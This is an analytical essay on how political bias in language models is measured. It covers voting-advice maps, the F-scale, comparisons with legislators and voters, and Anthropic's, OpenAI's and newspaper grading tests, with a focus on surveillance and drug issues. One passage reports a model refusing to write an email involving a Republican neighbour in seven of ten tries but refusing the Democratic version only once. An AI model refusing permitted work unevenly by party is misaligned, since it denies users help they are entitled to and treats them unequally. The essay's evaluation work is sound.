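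In all three countries, the models were economically centre-left, agreed most often with left-wing and green parties, and were far from radical-right parties. In the Netherlands, their economic positions were similar to those of progressive parties such as D66 and GroenLinks-PvdA, but their cultural positions were much more traditional, a difference that a left-right score would have missed. The progressive parties scored around 1 to 2 on the cultural axis, while the models scored around 5 to 6, close to the Christian Democrats.

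In Spain, the models lay almost on a diagonal line across the map. A model's position on one axis nearly determined its position on the other, so the second axis added little information about how the models differed. A second axis can therefore be useful in one country and mostly redundant in another, even with the same method and many of the same models.

Chen and colleagues left out one party at a time and predicted its position from its votes. Their predictions accounted for between 81% and 97% of the variation in the experts' ratings. This shows that the votes contain enough information to recover two ratings that experts had already defined, but not that two axes are enough to describe the votes.

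A two-axis map could easily miss an issue that cuts across both axes. Suppose a far-left party and a far-right party oppose a surveillance bill, and their average position on each axis is about the same as that of the bill's supporters. Votes on the bill then don't vary with either rating, so the bill will tend to get little weight. A model could support every such bill without moving much on the map. Low discrimination causes the same problem on the single axis of a left-right test.

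Like the Swedish test, this one can't detect disagreement within parties. For Spain, Chen and colleagues reduced more than 270,000 individual votes to each party's majority position. Having nine or more parties partly makes up for this, because a dispute that would divide a large American party may separate two smaller European ones from each other.

Chen and colleagues give no separate results for surveillance, drugs or civil liberties, although their records contain the data needed to produce them. A researcher could select the proposals on data retention or cannabis and count how often each model supported them. The records cover thousands of proposals, so there might be enough on one issue to distinguish a consistent position from a few unusual answers.

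The study also measured how sure each model was of its vote:

certainty = max(P₊, P₋) / (P₊ + P₋)

P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that the model assigns to "for" and "against". The result is 0.5 when both are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain. OpenAI's two models were usually close to 1, while several small models were often much less certain. On a single issue, this could help distinguish a model with a firm view from one whose vote is nearly random.

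In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues kept each proposal's text the same but told the models it came from a particular party, naming every party in turn. They measured how much each model's support changed from when no party was named. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini became markedly less supportive of proposals attributed to right-wing parties. Such a reaction could distort a test about surveillance, because a model, like some American voters, might support a power when one party asks for it and oppose the same power when another does. Testers would need to leave out party names or vary them.

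### A scale from democratic to authoritarian

Some researchers argue that how a country chooses and limits its leaders is a separate dimension that left-right tests omit. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used three methods to test eight models in English and Mandarin.

The first test was the F-scale, a set of 30 statements that psychologists developed in 1950 to measure authoritarian attitudes. The models rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 6. In English, average scores ranged from 1.89 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to just under 3. All the models scored higher in Mandarin, and Llama 4 Maverick reached 3.86, slightly above the scale's midpoint of 3.5.

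Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues then asked the models 39 questions about the current leader of each of 197 countries, such as whether the model approved of the leader's handling of the economy. They converted the answers to a scale from −1 to 1. In English, every model rated democratic leaders higher on average than other leaders, by about 0.14 to 0.24 points. The gap was smaller in Mandarin for most models.

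Finally, the researchers asked the models to name role models from 222 nationalities. In English, an average of 38% of the people named were political figures, and a grader model classified 36% of those figures as authoritarian. In Mandarin, the shares were 45% and 42%. The models may have treated "role model" as meaning a famous person, since adding a definition that stressed positive values usually reduced the share of authoritarian figures.

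These results capture something that neither axis of the Political Compass test isolates, but they don't measure a model's position on surveillance or drugs. Both sides in the American argument about warrants accept elections and courts, so a model could take either side and get the same score for its view of democratic leaders. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also left civil rights out of the questions about leaders, because including them would have favoured democracies.

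The F-scale can count concern for privacy as authoritarian. Agreeing that people are increasingly "prying into matters that should remain personal and private" raises the score. On the Political Compass test, worrying about official surveillance makes a respondent look more libertarian. A model with a consistent concern for privacy could therefore look more authoritarian on the F-scale and less so on the Political Compass, although the F-scale statement is about people in general and the Political Compass one is about the state.

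### Separate scores for policy areas

Researchers can report each policy area separately instead of adding more axes. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) did this in *Beyond prompt brittleness* with statements from seven European countries' voting advice questionnaires, which help voters find the party closest to their views. The researchers reworded the statements to check that a model's answers were stable, and examined whether its positions were consistent within each area.

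The larger models agreed most with left-wing parties overall. They leaned left on the environment, the welfare state and social freedoms, but supported law and order, which the study treats as a right-wing position. They had no consistent preference on foreign policy or migration. Combining these positions into one left-right score would have shown only a moderate lean to the left.

The support for law and order is surprising because nearly all the models in Sakhawat and colleagues' study had libertarian scores on the Political Compass test. The two studies used different models and questions, so the difference could have several causes. But the same model could favour strict policing and still get a libertarian score because of its views on sex, religion and family life.

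A law and order score comes closer than a general social score to measuring the disputes within both American parties, but it still combines several issues. A model could favour long sentences for repeat offenders and oppose searches without a warrant, and a single law and order score would hide that difference.

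## Language models placed on the same scale as legislators, judges and voters

It is hard to tell whether a model's views on law and order are unusual without comparing them with people's answers to the same questions. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 language models with American legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters, using bills, court cases and survey questions on which these people had already taken sides. They conclude that the models look moderate overall because strongly partisan positions on different issues offset each other. If they are right, a left-right average can hide slants in real models as well as in invented ones such as Model B.

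| Comparison group | Questions | Role given to the model | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,327 members of Congress since 2007 | 1,221 floor votes | Member of the House | Yes, no or abstain |
| 16 Supreme Court justices since 2006 | 1,749 cases | Supreme Court justice | One side, the other or neither |
| 60,000 people surveyed in 2022 | 46 policy questions | US voter | Support or oppose |

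Each prompt told the model to pretend to be the person in the third column. The researchers left out committee and procedural votes because giving the models enough context would have been hard. They had individual justices' votes for only 1,444 of the cases.

The voters' answers come from the Cooperative Election Study. Many of its respondents chose to join a panel run by the polling company YouGov, as Schaffner and Kuriwaki explain in *Cooperative Election Study FAQs*. The final data leave out some respondents to make the sample representative.

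Playing a role could change a model's answers, so Aldahoul and colleagues repeated the survey with other instructions. They measured agreement with the original answers using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two sets of answers agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. For 33 models that usually took a side, kappa averaged 0.77 when only the wording changed, 0.72 when the prompt assigned no role, and 0.62 when the prompt told the model to answer "as an LLM". Some other models depended heavily on the role. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave usable answers to 87% of the questions when it played a voter but only 2% without a role, so its survey results are a poor guide to what it would tell a user.

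### Comparisons with Congress and the Supreme Court

Aldahoul and colleagues used a version of NOMINATE to place members of Congress and language models on a two-dimensional map. On the first dimension, which separates Democrats from Republicans, the models were mostly to the left of the Republicans and covered much of the space between the parties.

Aldahoul and colleagues interpret the second dimension as civil rights and social justice, and report that the models are more liberal on it than most Democrats. Their description is inconsistent, because they call the positive end of the dimension conservative but place most models above the Republicans and describe those models as liberal. Since the direction of a dimension is arbitrary, this result is hard to rely on.

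The moderate result on the first dimension is also weak evidence of moderate views. Members of Congress usually know who sponsored a bill and how their party wants them to vote, while the models received only a description. Aldahoul and colleagues note that the text rarely makes clear which side is conservative. A model that can't identify the conservative side may vote with each party some of the time, and the method will then place it between them.

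Some of the more extreme positions may be noise too. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, was among the most liberal on the map. But when the researchers changed the order of the answer options for bills from the 2023–24 Congress, its votes under the different orders matched slightly less often than they would by chance.

On the one-dimensional Supreme Court scale, every model was to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, two moderately conservative justices. But most models agreed about equally often with Democratic and Republican appointees, partly because many cases are decided unanimously or nearly so.

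### Comparisons with voters

The models looked much more partisan when compared with voters. Aldahoul and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of answers that varies most from person to person. On the resulting scale, strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every model scored below zero, on the Democratic side. GPT-4o was to the left of the average strong Democrat. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, one of the most conservative models, was only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

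A model's place can depend heavily on which group it is compared with. GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was one of the most conservative models on the map of Congress but one of the most liberal on the voter scale.

The voter scale accounts for 32% of the variation in people's answers. Some of the rest is noise, so this figure alone doesn't show how much the scale misses.

The survey was a poor test of views on surveillance and drug policy. The 2022 questions covered health care, guns, immigration, abortion, climate, policing, government spending and a miscellaneous group labeled "executive orders" in the results. No group was specifically about surveillance or drugs, although the eight policing questions could include one on drug sentences, for example. Some of the 1,221 floor votes may concern surveillance, but Aldahoul and colleagues don't report the votes by subject.

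### Do opposing positions offset each other?

Aldahoul and colleagues also scored the models on each group of survey questions. They set the average strong Democrat at 0 and the average strong Republican at 1, which put the median voter near 0.30. About half of the models' positions were below 0 and about 3% were above 1. In the 2022 results, 12 positions were above 1: five on gun control, three on abortion, three on policing and one on immigration.

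A model can score below 0 without holding extreme views. On health care, 32 of the 39 models in the 2022 results have the same score, −0.21, probably because they gave the liberal answer to every question. The average strong Democrat gives some conservative answers, so a model that never does will score further left.

The published scores on guns and policing are a real example of what an average can hide. The last column is their average.

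| | Gun control | Policing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Grok 4 | 1.05 | −0.18 | 0.44 |
| Mistral Large | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.45 |

Grok 4 was to the right of the average strong Republican on guns and to the left of the average strong Democrat on policing, like Model B, which favours both gun ownership and limits on the police. Mistral Large had nearly the opposite combination, like Model C, which always favours restrictions. Grok 4 and Mistral Large have almost identical averages, both close to the median voter's.

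Across all eight issues, the median voter's scores average 0.30, and only five of the 39 models have an average within 0.1 of that. Four of the five (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.2, Falcon 3 and Phi 3.5 MoE) score below 0 on at least one issue and above 1 on another. The fifth, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scores between 0 and 1 on every issue.

The study's explanation therefore fits most of the models near the middle of the survey scale. The other 34 models average further left, so they have no moderate score to explain. The survey scores can't show why the models looked more moderate next to legislators and justices, because those comparisons used different questions.

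The issue scores may also be unstable, since each depends on only four to eight questions. On abortion, Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.70 with the 2022 questions but −0.21 with a set from 2024, and Falcon 3 fell from 1.23 to 0.50. A model with a settled position on abortion should score about the same on both sets. The 2024 results combine guns and policing into one score, so they can't confirm that Grok 4 and Mistral Large take opposite sides on the two issues.

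### What the variance adds

Aldahoul and colleagues also measured how inconsistent the answers were. They coded each conservative survey answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1, then calculated the variance. For bills and cases, they coded a model's vote by whether it matched the Republican or the Democratic majority. Because each answer or vote has only two possible values, the variance depends only on the average and can be converted back into a split between the two sides.

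| Answers | Variance | Split that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Models, survey (mean) | 0.60 | 82% to 18% |
| Strong partisans, survey (mean) | 0.61 | 81% to 19% |
| Median voter, survey | 0.79 | 73% to 27% |
| Models, bills (median) | 0.66 | 79% to 21% |
| Models, cases (median) | 0.99 | 55% to 45% |

The models' survey answers were typically more one-sided than the median voter's, and about as one-sided as a strong partisan's. That is evidence against the claim that models resemble moderate voters who hold a mixture of strong views.

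Only the models' votes on court cases were split almost evenly between the parties, though Aldahoul and colleagues describe the votes on bills that way too. The variance of 0.66 for bills means that a model sided with one party about 79% of the time. The near-even split on cases could come from guessing, from firm views that cut across party lines, or from both.

Their second measure of inconsistency has a similar weakness. They applied the exam formula to the survey answers and treated a smaller standard error, meaning a more precise estimate of someone's position, as a sign of inconsistency. In this formula, the information from one question is

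b² · P · (1 − P)

where b is the question's discrimination and P is the probability of a yes. It is greatest when P is 50%, so people near the middle tend to have smaller standard errors. If two people answer the same questions and end up with the same estimated position, they also have the same standard error, however different their answers were.

The researchers also compared three models before and after the training that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant. Before that training, two were close to the political centre and Llama 3.1 70B leaned towards the Democrats. Afterwards, all three were close to strong Democrats. This suggests that much of the lean comes from the later training, whereas Brookings emphasised the text models first learn from.

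Aldahoul and colleagues add that this training seems to make a model's views more coherent, because the variance in its answers fell. But Llama's variance fell from 0.77 to 0.57 simply because it gave 8 conservative answers out of 46 instead of 12.

### Replaying real conversations

Because few people ask a chatbot to vote on a bill, Aldahoul and colleagues ran a more realistic test. They asked five newer models the first substantive political question from each of 1,019 political conversations that US users had held with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

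Three judge models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral's Magistral) labelled each answer conservative, liberal or neutral. They saw the original answer and the five new ones together, without the names of the models that wrote them. The results cover the 883 conversations for which all three judges gave valid judgments. An answer counts as conservative or liberal only if at least two judges chose that label. The net lean is the percentage of liberal answers minus the percentage of conservative ones.

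| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Net liberal lean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | 6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | 18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | 23.5 |

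About a third of Grok 4.1 Fast's answers had a political label, compared with about a fifth of Claude's and DeepSeek's. A single score would still make Grok look the most balanced of the five newer models, because it had the lowest net lean. It leaned liberal on criminal justice and economic systems, but conservative by 12.5 points on surveillance and privacy and by 5.7 points on war and the military, where every other model leaned liberal.

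Roughly a third of the Grok answers labelled conservative came from 66 prompts about alternate histories involving the Nazis. The judges labelled 59.4% of its answers to these prompts, or about 39, conservative. It is unclear what the label means for such stories, which have little to do with the disputes between today's American parties.

The surveillance result may also rest on very few answers, since Aldahoul and colleagues don't report how many conversations were about surveillance and privacy. A lean of 12.5 points could come from only 16 answers, if two more were conservative than liberal.

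The judges often disagreed as well. Across all topics, the average kappa between pairs of judges was 0.38. If two judges would agree on 60% of answers by chance, a kappa of 0.38 means they agreed on about 75%. Anthropic and Mistral each made both a judge and one of the newer models, although Aldahoul and colleagues write that no judge came from a laboratory whose models were tested.

### What "conservative" can mean on surveillance

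Even if the judges had always agreed, their label would not show which side Grok took. They might label an answer "conservative" for defending the intelligence agencies' powers, as most House Republicans did in the 2013 vote on phone records. They might also use that label for a warning that the FBI abuses those powers and should need a warrant, the majority Republican position in the 2024 vote. The category also includes privacy, so opposition to new rules on how companies use personal data might count as conservative too.

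Aldahoul and colleagues call Grok's pattern conservative on "security and national strength", which suggests support for surveillance. But they also say it fits a "libertarian-populist" profile, and libertarians usually oppose surveillance.

Judge models may also fill in the meaning of political terms. O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to place politicians and texts on ideological scales. The models interpreted undefined terms to suit the context, and their scores often varied much less when the researchers informally explained what they meant. GPT-3.5's scores for US senators closely matched those from standard methods, such as ones based on roll-call votes. But placing senators is easier than labelling an answer about surveillance, because most senators clearly belong to one side of the left-right axis.

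The judges also ranked the six answers from most conservative to most liberal, which may have encouraged them to label each answer relative to the others. If five answers strongly criticised a surveillance programme and Grok's presented both sides, a judge might have called Grok's answer conservative. Asking the judges whether each answer favoured wider or narrower surveillance powers would have given a clearer result.

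In a separate experiment with 1,523 Americans, Aldahoul and colleagues found that models told to argue for one side of an issue moved people's positions about 11 percentage points further towards that side than models not told to take a side. The latter had no detectable effect, so a slant in ordinary answers may change few minds in a single conversation. The experiment did not cover surveillance.

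## Tests by AI developers and a newspaper that grade a model's answers

AI developers also use language models to grade other models' answers. Anthropic's grader compares two answers without having to label either one liberal or conservative, while OpenAI's checks one answer at a time for particular kinds of bias. Either test could show whether a model treats both sides of a cross-cutting issue fairly, but only if the designers included the issue and chose the right sides.

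### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic released an automated version of its test in November 2025. The test covers 60 broad categories of American political debate, such as education policy, police reform and abortion, which the designers divided into 150 topics, each with two opposing positions. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the designers turned these positions into requests with phrases such as "argue that" and "what research backs up the position that". Each topic has nine types of task, so the test has 1,350 pairs of prompts.

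The model answers the two prompts in a pair separately. A grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then reads both answers and decides whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. It judges arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, and stories and jokes on originality and how well they hold attention. A model that defended one position in three detailed paragraphs and the other in a few bullet points would do badly, according to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025).

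The testers use the probability that the grader assigns to "similarly helpful". If it is above 0.5, the pair counts as even-handed. All pairs have equal weight, so

even-handedness = pairs with a probability above 0.5 / all pairs

Anthropic measures refusals separately, which makes sense because two equally useless answers could count as similarly helpful. It also measures how often a model acknowledges opposing views.

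| Model | Score published | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | November 2025 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 99% |

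The April scores come from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports the October scores. The site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for those scores. It also gave 36 pairs of its own to Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and two judge models from other companies rated 34 to 36 of each model's pairs as even-handed. With so few pairs, the margins of error ran from 82% to 100%, too wide to tell a score of 95% from one of 99%.

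The 2025 comparison between companies did not test all the models under quite the same conditions. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their usual standing instructions, which in Claude's case include a direction to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference.

### What the pairs can detect

A paired test has a big advantage over a left-right average, because slants in opposite directions can't cancel out. Model B, the invented model that always favours liberty, has a left-right average of 0. If it also wrote better arguments for liberty than for restrictions, it would fail a paired test on all four topics, because the score depends only on whether the two answers are equally good.

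The designers also don't need to decide which side is left-wing. One prompt could ask for an argument that the FBI should need a warrant to search the Section 702 collection for an American's messages, and the other for an argument that it should not. The pair would work equally well in 2013 and 2024, although the majority of each party's House members switched sides on surveillance limits between those years.

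But a pair like this needs an issue that divides the two camps. Anthropic illustrates its method with a pair about Democratic and Republican health care policies, an issue on which the parties disagree. The same kind of pair would not suit a surveillance law with supporters and opponents in both parties.

In The Stochastic Parrot's test, which used pairs of requests that differed by party, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused to write an email involving a Republican neighbour in seven of ten attempts but refused the Democratic version only once. This is evidence that the model treats the parties' supporters unequally, but the test doesn't measure whether it favours one side on surveillance.

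Some pairs may also leave out a third position. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, a commenter quotes a pair from Anthropic's data in which one position is that Israel's treatment of Palestinians is systematic oppression and the other is that its policies are legitimate self-defence. The pair has no prompt for the view that the policies are neither oppressive nor justified. The commenter also complains that the prompts are calm and read like exam questions, unlike what an angry user would type.

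The test is better at detecting unequal help than at detecting opinions the model expresses. Some prompts ask whether the model would support a policy. But if a model said it supported a warrant requirement and opposed searches without warrants, and explained both answers equally well, the grader might reasonably rate them as similarly helpful, even though both favor requiring warrants.

Anthropic's training goals also rely partly on the left-right axis. It has trained Claude to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". A model could do this and still always argue for limits on surveillance, because that position wouldn't reveal whether it was conservative or liberal. Anthropic has also trained Claude to avoid giving opinions on controversial subjects. Its examples are abortion, gun control, political parties, immigration and social justice, and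 don't include surveillance or drugs. Claude might still generalise from these examples to other disputes.

### How reliable the grader is

The 0.5 threshold can hide a small but consistent slant. Suppose the grader assigns a 55% probability that two answers about warrants are similarly helpful, 40% that the argument for warrants is better, and 5% that the argument against them is better. If this happened on all nine pairs about warrants, every pair would count as even-handed, even though the grader rated the argument for warrants eight times as likely to be better as the argument against.

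A grader may also share the slant of the model it is grading. If Claude is slanted toward arguments for warrants, it may not mark down another Claude model for writing the opposing argument badly. Anthropic compared graders on a sample of 250 prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the judgments about even-handedness.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs pass. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was only 0.55. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

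chance agreement = (0.92 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.82

so two graders with the same pass rates would have agreed on about 82% of the pairs by luck. Human graders agreed with each other less often than the models did, on 85% of the pairs in a similar test.

The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair when one answer was only a statement that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it, or when both answers were helpful but one was noticeably more persuasive. Claude graded these pairs as failures. Claude's stricter grading is better for finding a slant on surveillance, because a capable model is more likely to write a slightly weaker argument for one side than to refuse.

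### How much one issue affects the score

Anthropic has published its list of topics, but its description of the list includes only three of the 60 categories and doesn't give the number of topics on surveillance, drugs or civil liberties. One of the three, police reform, overlaps with civil liberties. Even without a full count, one can still calculate how much a few topics could affect the score.

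Suppose that five of the 150 topics are cross-cutting, and that a model favours one side so strongly that it fails every pair on all five. It fails 5 × 9 = 45 pairs, and its score falls by

45 / 1,350 = 3.3 percentage points

A model that would otherwise have scored 97% gets about 94% if it is completely one-sided on five issues. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also roughly three points apart in 2025, and Anthropic described them as similarly even-handed. Someone comparing only the total scores would have no reason to suspect that a model was one-sided on those five issues.

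The 2026 scores allow less of this. If the test still has 1,350 pairs, a score that rounds to 99% allows at most 20 failures. A model could then fail all nine pairs on at most two topics, or two of the nine pairs on each of ten topics, which would be a much weaker slant. So a score of 99% is fairly strong evidence against large slants on the topics in the test, including any cross-cutting ones, but it is no evidence about topics the designers left out.

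Results for each topic would be more informative than the total, especially if they showed which answer the grader preferred. Nine pairs are few, but they are enough to reveal a model that always favours the same side. If a model had no real preference, and the grader nevertheless called one answer better every time, the chance that all nine choices favoured the same position would be

2 × (1/2)⁹ = 1/256

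Across 150 such topics, this would happen by luck 0.6 times on average. The real chance would be somewhat higher if one badly worded position affected all nine pairs. Other researchers could do this analysis because Anthropic has published the prompts and grading instructions.

Anthropic suggests that an ideal test might give more weight to topics that matter more to the public. This would bring the score closer to what users notice, but if few people named surveillance, for example, as an important issue, a model's answers about it would count for even less than they do now.

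Anthropic also notes that the test focuses on current American politics and covers only single answers to short prompts, so it can't detect a slant that builds up over a conversation. Repeat runs can produce somewhat different scores, and Anthropic warns that other measures of political bias might give quite different results.

### OpenAI's five slants

OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, has about 500 prompts on 100 topics. OpenAI took topics such as immigration and energy independence from the main parties' platforms, and topics such as gender roles and parenting from cultural disputes. A party that is split on an issue has some reason to leave it out of its platform or write about it vaguely, so this method may overlook cross-cutting issues.

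Each topic has five prompts, which OpenAI calls "liberal charged", "liberal neutral", "neutral", "conservative neutral" and "conservative charged". Unlike Anthropic's prompts, the charged ones sound as if angry users wrote them. In the liberal charged prompt on immigration, the user accuses the government of funding racist militarisation of the border, and in the conservative charged one, the user describes an invasion and suggests using the military. The neutral prompt is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy.

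A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased) on five kinds of biased behaviour, which OpenAI calls "axes": dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing personal opinions, covering an issue selectively and refusing to engage without a good reason. These axes are not dimensions of political opinion, so they don't separate views on civil liberties from views on taxes. A model that was biased in all five ways might always favour the same political side.

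The political sides come from the five slants, which are based on the assumption that each issue has a liberal and a conservative side. Immigration fits this assumption well. Here is one realistic attempt to write the prompts for surveillance without a warrant.

| Slant | Possible prompt | Position on warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal charged | Why do we let Trump's FBI spy on immigrants and protesters without a warrant? | For |
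| Liberal neutral | How do searches without a warrant affect minority groups? | Leans for |
| Neutral | What are the arguments for and against requiring a warrant? | Neither |
| Conservative neutral | How has the FBI misused its surveillance powers? | Leans for |
| Conservative charged | Why does the deep state get to spy on patriots without a warrant? | For |

The four slanted prompts sound liberal or conservative, but all of them come from people who distrust the FBI, and none comes from someone who thinks a warrant rule would help terrorists. A model that always argued for warrants might agree with the liberal and conservative users equally often, so comparing its answers across the slants would not reveal this bias. The test also couldn't show whether the model dismisses the views of users who support the FBI's powers.

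The designer could instead make the conservative prompts defend surveillance, which would match the 2013 House vote but not the 2024 one. Either way, many liberals and conservatives would disagree with the prompts that carry their label.

The simplest solution is to keep the five levels but name them after the two sides of the issue. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a benchmark with 20 issues, does this to avoid reducing every issue to a liberal-conservative axis. Its prompts range from "strongly for" to "strongly against" a policy.

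OpenAI's grader might detect a slant on surveillance even with badly chosen prompts. If a model answered the neutral question with only the arguments for warrants, the grader should penalise it for selective coverage, whatever party it associated with those arguments. As with Anthropic's test, biased answers in opposite directions wouldn't cancel out. But the test would have to include the topic, whose effect on the overall average would be small. Even if scores rose by 0.5 on every prompt for five of the 100 topics, the average would rise by only 0.025. For comparison, OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o.

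OpenAI's newer models in the 2025 test, GPT-5 instant and GPT-5 thinking, had bias scores about 30% lower than the older ones. All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and worse on charged ones, particularly liberal ones. OpenAI's own reference answers, which it wrote to illustrate objectivity, didn't get a bias score of zero. The test began with American English. It excludes answers that rely on web search, so it can't detect a slant in a model's choice of sources.

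OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. But most answers have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations, which found that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the share were the same for ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI's estimate would mean that fewer than one in 575 political answers showed signs of bias. That rate is low, but its accuracy depends on whether the grader recognises bias on issues that don't divide the parties.

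### The Washington Post's test and a replication

*The Washington Post* used a simpler measure in 2026. It asked six models 30 political questions and recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%. The figure was 50% for Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab markets as conservative, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

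A critic repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and argued that its method had produced most of the slant. The newspaper had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at the level of a 14- or 15-year-old, and not to give "the essay" a title. Thirty words leave little room for two sides of an argument, and the word "essay" may have suggested that the model should argue for one of them. The critic first removed the word limit, then the other instructions, and finally the questions on which one of the supposed sides had little support.

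| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 80% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the same instructions | Similar | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions, fewer questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The grading doesn't explain the difference, because the critic's main judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave 178 of the newspaper's 180 answers the same labels they had originally received. The results therefore depended heavily on the instructions and the choice of questions, much as Political Compass scores depend on how testers ask the questions.

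The replication did not show that the models were neutral, because an answer can contain both sides and still clearly favour one. In the final set of answers, the judge found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. So the newspaper was probably right about the direction of the slant, but its headline figures greatly exaggerate how often these models leave out the other side when a user asks an ordinary question.

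### What the replication's filter does to cross-cutting issues

The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the answer labelled left and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the answer labelled right. The percentages in the final results are consistent with 19 of the 30 questions passing. One that failed was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The test had treated "yes" as the right-wing answer, but large majorities of both parties oppose such conquest, so arguing only against it is poor evidence of a left-wing slant.

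The filter often keeps cross-cutting issues. If 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans favour the answer labelled left, then 52% of Republicans favour the other answer, and the question easily passes. The next table shows the rule applied to polls and votes on marijuana, surveillance and sentencing, with legal marijuana, limits on surveillance and opposition to long sentences labelled left.

| Question | Democrats choosing "left" | Republicans choosing "right" | Result |
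|---|---|---|---|
| Legal marijuana for recreational as well as medical use (2026 poll) | 67% | 55% | Kept |
| Legal marijuana in any form (2026 poll) | 94% | 16% | Removed |
| Limits on phone-record collection (2013 House vote) | 57% | 59% | Kept |
| Warrants for Section 702 searches (2024 House vote) | 40% | 40% | Kept |
| "Three strikes" sentences (2016–18 surveys, liberal and conservative thirds) | 28% | 95% | Removed |

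The rule gives sensible results for marijuana. It keeps the question about recreational use, which many people in both parties disagree on, and removes the one most people agree on.

But it keeps the 2024 question on warrants even though the labels are the wrong way round, since more Republicans than Democrats supported a warrant requirement. With D for the share of Democrats who choose the left answer and R for the share of Republicans who choose the right answer, and assuming that everyone chooses one or the other,

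party gap = D + R − 100

The rule requires only that D and R are each at least 30, so the gap can be anywhere from −40 to 100 points. A negative gap means the label doesn't match the parties. A model that argued only for warrants would then get a left-wing mark for taking the more popular position among Republicans.

The sentencing question narrowly meets the rule for removal, although more than a quarter of the liberal third opposed these sentences. A chatbot that gave only the arguments against them would leave out the view of most people in both groups, and the filtered test would not detect the omission.

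The filter also can't distinguish a real division from the near-even split that occurs when people have no settled view. Because it can only remove questions, it wouldn't add questions about surveillance to a test that lacked them. On the questions that remain, the share of answers presenting both sides is a useful measure even when the labels are wrong, because an answer that gives the arguments for and against warrants counts as balanced whichever side the tester calls left.

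### Promptfoo's left-right scale

Promptfoo, which makes software for testing language models, used a scale particularly unsuitable for these issues. In 2025 it told four models to say in one sentence, without hedging, whether they agreed or disagreed with each of 2,500 political statements. A grader then rated each answer on a seven-point scale from 1 to 0. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes the left end as "socialist, progressive" and the right as "conservative, libertarian".

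Conservatives and libertarians often agree on taxes but often disagree on drugs and surveillance. A grader could rate an answer supporting a marijuana ban as strongly right-wing because it is conservative, and an answer opposing the ban as strongly right-wing because it is libertarian. It could also rate opposition to the ban as strongly left-wing, because many progressives share it. The instructions give no way to choose between these ratings, so the score would depend on which group the grader associated with the answer.

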